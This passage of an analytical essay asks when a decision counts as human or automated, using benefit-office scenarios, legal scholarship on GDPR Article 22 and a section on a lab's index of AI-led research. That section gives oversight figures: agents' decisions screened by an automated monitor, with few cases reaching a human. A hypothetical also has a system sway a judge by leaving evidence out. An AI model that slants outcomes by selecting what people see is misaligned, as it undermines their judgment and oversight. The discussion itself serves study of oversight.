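2. A person can hand over research, data entry and drafting and still do the weighing herself.
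3. A good exchange with the system gives her the opportunity to weigh considerations, but doesn't show that she did.
4. So when the criteria conflict, the reasons that settled the outcome should prevail. Labour and communication are mainly evidence of whose reasons those were.

Labour still matters in its own right when nobody weighs anything, as with the judge who flips a coin.

This rule gives the expected verdict in both cases, but a system can influence someone's reasons by choosing what they see. Suppose the landlord had sent a message agreeing to wait for the rent, and the system left it out of both the evidence summary and the bundle of documents. The judge would sincerely give her own reasons, but the omission may have decided the case.

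Under the first premise, the classification depends on whether the judge's weighing settled the question. She can still have made the decision when evidence was missing, since lawyers leave things out too. If she could have learned of the message from the tenant or his lawyer and decided on what she heard, she made the decision, perhaps badly. If she relied entirely on the system's selection, and it left only one reasonable conclusion, her weighing had nothing to settle, and the order would be dominantly automated even though she could defend it fluently.

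The rule is difficult to apply because nobody can observe reasons directly, but that doesn't justify replacing it with a rule about something easier to observe. Courts can't observe intentions either, yet they distinguish murder from manslaughter by inferring intentions from what people did and said.

### Letting the purpose choose

People have different purposes in asking who made a decision. An applicant may want to know who can explain why she was refused, which makes reasons important. A manager planning next year's staffing cares about labour. Someone designing an appeals process may care most about communication, because the applicant needs a person who can respond to new evidence. Perhaps the criterion should depend on the purpose in each case.

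Lawyers already do something similar. Binns and Veale say that whether and when an organisation owes someone an explanation under Article 22 of the GDPR depends on the circumstances and on the kind of protection the GDPR aims to provide. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, praises this approach.

An office could choose whichever purpose suits it, calling the clerk's refusal human when an applicant demands a review and automated when someone wants to blame the clerk. A defender of this approach would reply that the purpose has to come from the rule being applied, and that lawmakers should state it in advance. The same refusal could still get different labels under different rules, but this need not be a contradiction, since a person can be resident in a country for tax purposes but not for voting.

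This reply makes the rule workable for law, but it has a weakness as an account of who made the decision. The staffing manager needs to know only how many hours of work the claims took, not who decided them. When purposes differ this much, people are asking different questions, and it is clearer to name and answer each one separately. So purpose should determine whether to ask who made the decision, and justification should have priority in answering that question.

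### A hundred and one officers

Even if reasons have priority, an officer can judge some of them herself and accept the system's judgment on others. Suppose a claim involves 100 small questions, such as whether a particular payment counts as income. Officer 0 answers all of them herself. Officer 1 adopts the system's answer to one question, officer 2 adopts its answers to two, and so on up to officer 100, who adopts all of its answers.

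Officer 0's decision is dominantly human and officer 100's is dominantly automated. Yet adopting one more answer out of 100 never seems enough to change who made the decision. If one more answer never changes this, officer 100's decision must be human too. Philosophers call this kind of puzzle a sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap, because removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap.

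One solution is to say that a sharp line exists. "Mainly" suggests more than half, so if all the questions matter equally, officer 51's decision would be the first automated one. But if a question about the tenancy matters more than one about a bus fare, the halfway point moves, and nobody can say exactly how far. The ResQu share has no natural cut-off either. Some philosophers would insist that the line exists but that we can't know where it is. This avoids the paradox, but an office can't apply the line without knowing where it is.

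Another solution is to add a middle category. We could call the decisions of officers 35 to 65 equally shared, which sounds right for officer 50. This replaces one arbitrary line with two, since officer 34 is hardly different from officer 35. But the mistakes are less serious, because calling a shared decision human is not as bad as calling an automated one human.

There may also be no fact about whether officer 50's decision is human or automated. Every reasonable way of weighing the 100 questions makes officer 3's decision human and officer 97's automated. For officer 50, reasonable weightings give different answers, and there may be nothing further that makes one of them correct. This is probably the best account of the middle of the series. Lawmakers can still draw a line, as they do with the voting age, because an election needs a rule even though people don't suddenly become wiser when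 they turn eighteen.

Most real files are less evenly balanced than this series. Suppose a household is well within every limit, and the only doubtful question is whether the applicant's partner lives with her. Whoever answers that question settles the claim. Whether the officer has kept the decision or handed it to the system therefore depends on whether the officer investigates that question or adopts the system's answer, regardless of who answered the other 99. In a difficult case, it is worth looking for the question that determined the outcome before concluding that the case cannot be classified.

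### Dropping the distinction

Some legal scholars think the distinction between human and automated decisions causes more problems than it solves. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adams-Prassl examines the purposes of the right in Article 22, from making decisions accurate to protecting dignity, and concludes that it has failed to achieve any of them. He wants the law to foster human agency by involving people "before, after, and above the loop" instead of relying on a general right to a human in the loop. In the benefit office, this might mean consulting claimants before buying the system, hearing appeals afterwards, and giving someone the power to suspend the system if it goes wrong.

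His pessimism about accuracy has some support, since human reviewers missed many of the errors that Michigan's MIDAS system made. But the right to a human decision may have failed partly because of quasi-automation. If an office promises people a human decision but only rubber-stamps the system's output, we can learn little from their disappointment about what a real human decision would have achieved.

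Discrimination is a stronger reason to look beyond whether a decision is labelled human or automated. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, observes that many of the risks are similar for fully and partly automated decisions, since people may follow the computer's advice. He describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications. The program learned from earlier admissions files, in which staff had discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, and it reproduced the bias. A woman whom the program marked down would have been no better off if a member of staff had signed her rejection without question.

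The law on indirect discrimination already applies without classifying a decision as human or automated. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* explains that the test is whether an apparently neutral practice disadvantages a protected group and whether the organisation can objectively justify the practice. Intent is irrelevant. An employer who rejects too many applicants of one ethnicity therefore faces the same test whether a recruiter, a system or both made the decisions.

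*When is a decision automated?*, an article about migration and asylum decisions, makes a more moderate proposal. It argues that the legal definitions miss the variety of systems that assist officials without replacing them, and suggests moving beyond the concept of "automated decisions". But its taxonomy of systems would complement the protection in the GDPR and the AI Act rather than replace it.

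The main reply to all these proposals is that something must still determine when rights and duties apply, including an applicant's right to human review. A law could give that right to everyone whose claim involved any software, but then an office that used a spreadsheet would owe the same review as one that used variant C. It could instead give the right to everyone who suffers a serious enough loss, which would work for appeals in general because they don't depend on who decided first. But a promise that a human will decide makes sense only if we can tell whether a human made the first decision and whether the reviewer then makes the second.

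Only some rules, therefore, depend on the distinction between human and automated decisions. Duties to test for bias or keep records can apply to any system that could affect an outcome. But a right to a human decision depends on the distinction, so anyone who wants to abolish the distinction has to be willing, as Adams-Prassl seems to be, to replace that right with something else.

### Who has to prove it

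If the label stays, the office has to apply it first, because it needs to know which rules apply before it sends any letters. But the office also has the most to gain from calling a decision "human". The officers know their cases but may misjudge or invent the reasons for their decisions. A regulator or court has less at stake, but it usually gets involved after a complaint and depends on whatever evidence the office kept.

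Each criterion needs its own evidence. An inspector can use job descriptions and system permissions to establish who performed which steps, and logs to establish what the officer saw. To establish the officer's reasons, the inspector has to rely mainly on her early notes and her answers to questions.

The applicant usually has none of this evidence. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* describes the same problem for a bank customer who suspects discrimination. She has to show at the outset that the bank's practice disproportionately affects a protected group, but she knows only about her own refusal. Trade secrets may prevent her from finding out how many other women the bank turned down. Similarly, someone who wants to prove that a system refused her benefit claim has only a letter with an officer's name at the bottom.

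This is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the office, which controls the records and can create better ones cheaply. But moving the burden isn't enough. In the office described earlier, the advice had changed about 15% of the outcomes that matched the recommendation. If this statistic were the only evidence, applicants who had to show that the advice probably changed their outcomes would all lose. If the office instead had to show that the advice probably didn't change them, it could cite the other 85% and win every time. Either way, the applicants whose outcomes were changed by the advice would get nothing.

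The rule therefore has to specify what evidence counts. The applicant could first show that the office used a system that recommended or produced an outcome in her case. The office would then have to produce evidence about her own file, such as a provisional answer with a reason. If it didn't, the decision would count as automated.

This rule will misclassify some careful officers who took no notes, and other officers will write notes by rote to satisfy it. Misclassification does little harm if the only consequence is that a second officer looks at the file. It does more harm if the office has to pay a fine, so a regulator that wants to impose one should have to prove its case in the usual way. The problem of rote notes is harder to solve. An inspector could compare the notes with the files and ask officers about a few of them, which would at least expose officers who write the same thing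 every time.

### A company classifies its own research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, is an attempt to classify mixed work. The company proposes three measurements: how much of its AI research and development is done by AI, how well people can oversee AI agents, and how it allocates computing power.

The R&D Automation Index is a prototype. The levels come from the research organisation Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists over sixty tasks in AI research and rates how far current AI automates each one.

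| Level | What AI contributes to the task |
|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing |
| 1, marginal | Occasional convenience, such as looking something up |
| 2, assists | Real improvements to parts of the task, while a human mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | Large chunks of the work under close direction, while a human still makes the calls |
| 4, leads | Most of the task from a high-level request, while a human supervises, corrects and approves |
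| 5, autonomous | The whole task, with little or no human involvement |

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the measured work as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work is at level 3 or 4, and none is at level 5. The index therefore depends heavily on where raters draw the line between collaborating and leading. If they became slightly more generous about what counts as "most of the task", a lot of work could change category even if people did it the same way. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective.

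In this case, Anthropic's own models did the rating, using Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A model might, for example, overrate work that resembles its own. It also has access only to what people wrote down, which shows little of the work of a researcher who thinks for an hour before typing one sentence.

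More importantly, the index classifies work, not decisions. The judge's eviction order and a clicking officer's approval in variant B would both fit level 4, since the system did most of the task and a person approved the result, even though the judge made the decision and the officer decided nothing. So the 26% doesn't mean that Claude makes a quarter of Anthropic's research decisions. Suppose Claude runs an experiment from start to finish and a researcher then decides, for reasons she can explain, to repeat it on a larger scale. The experiment is level 4, but the decision to expand it is hers. A few tasks on Epoch AI's list are themselves decisions, such as whether to scale up a particular training recipe. A level 4 rating for one of those would be better evidence of who decides, but it still wouldn't show whether the person who approved the choice understood it.

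Mint reports that Anthropic's research and engineering agents made more than a billion decisions in August. An automated monitor checked them and blocked about one in 47,000. A second automated system reviews the agents' activity afterwards, and about 50 cases a week reach a human. Most of these decisions are probably tiny, such as which file to open next, and people set many of the larger tasks. But if no human considered a particular choice and no instruction settled it, the choice is dominantly automated.

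Outside checks could make such figures more convincing. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on risk. It found that a survey about how staff used the company's model provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and how it framed its questions. METR also cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Work records avoid some of these problems, but it still matters who interprets them.

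Later in the year, METR reviewed internal data and interviewed staff to estimate how quickly Anthropic is developing its systems. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR put the pace at about twice that of a year earlier. It also quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that METR thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. He admits that the company redacted a lot, which makes METR's work harder for others to check. The review did not cover the index's ratings. Anthropic says it will let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor metrics like these. Those evaluators could rate a sample of the same work and compare their answers with the models'.

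### Verdicts on the benefit office

In the verdicts below, we give priority to the reasons that settled the outcome. When nobody knows those reasons, we presume the decision was automated if the system recommended or produced the outcome.

| Decision | Verdict | Facts that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Variant A, where the officer keeps her first view | Dominantly human | Her first view was a careless guess, and she kept it only because the score agreed |
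| Variant A, where she changes her view to fit the score | Dominantly automated | She reread the file and found a reason for the change |
| Variant B, with no evidence about the officer's reasons | Dominantly automated, by presumption | Her notes or answers show that she settled the claim on reasons from the file |
| Variant C, unflagged file | Dominantly automated | An officer had already settled the claim, and the system only carried out her instruction |
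| Variant C, flagged file | Dominantly human | The officer refuses the claim just because the system flagged it |

Variant A needs two verdicts because a risk score alone gives the officer no reasons to endorse. If she first writes "grant" and switches to "refuse" after seeing the score, without finding anything new in the file, she has deferred to it. An office that wants to defend variant A should ask for a short explanation whenever an officer changes her answer. Only a minority of files would need one if officers' first answers usually match the score.

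Variant B is the least settled, and no single label covers all 1,000 files. The careful officer's decisions are dominantly human and the clicking officer's are dominantly automated, even if both confirm the same recommendations. The trusting officer's decisions are dominantly automated when she sets aside her own view. When she agrees with the recommendation, her reasons and the system's output would each have been enough. She saw the recommendation first and would have followed it anyway, so the fairest label is probably "equally shared", and there may be no fact that makes the decision more human than automated, or more automated than human. The careful officer's label could also change if the file contained only what the system had selected and she had no way to find out more, because the selection might have settled the claim before she opened the file.

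The verdict on unflagged files in variant C is the most secure. It would stay the same if we learned that the system is accurate, that a manager accepts responsibility for it, or that a supervisor could have stopped the letter. If the supervisor started reading every file and deciding each claim herself before the letter went out, the verdict would change, but the office would no longer be using variant C.

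The flagged files get a human decision only if the officer assesses them afresh. Some officers will read a flag as a warning about the applicant, when it may only mean that the system's confidence was low. The office could reduce that risk by mixing the flagged files with a few randomly chosen ones and not telling officers which are which. The system would still choose which files to flag, so an applicant who waits three extra weeks because of a flag can complain about an automated decision, even if an officer then grants her claim.
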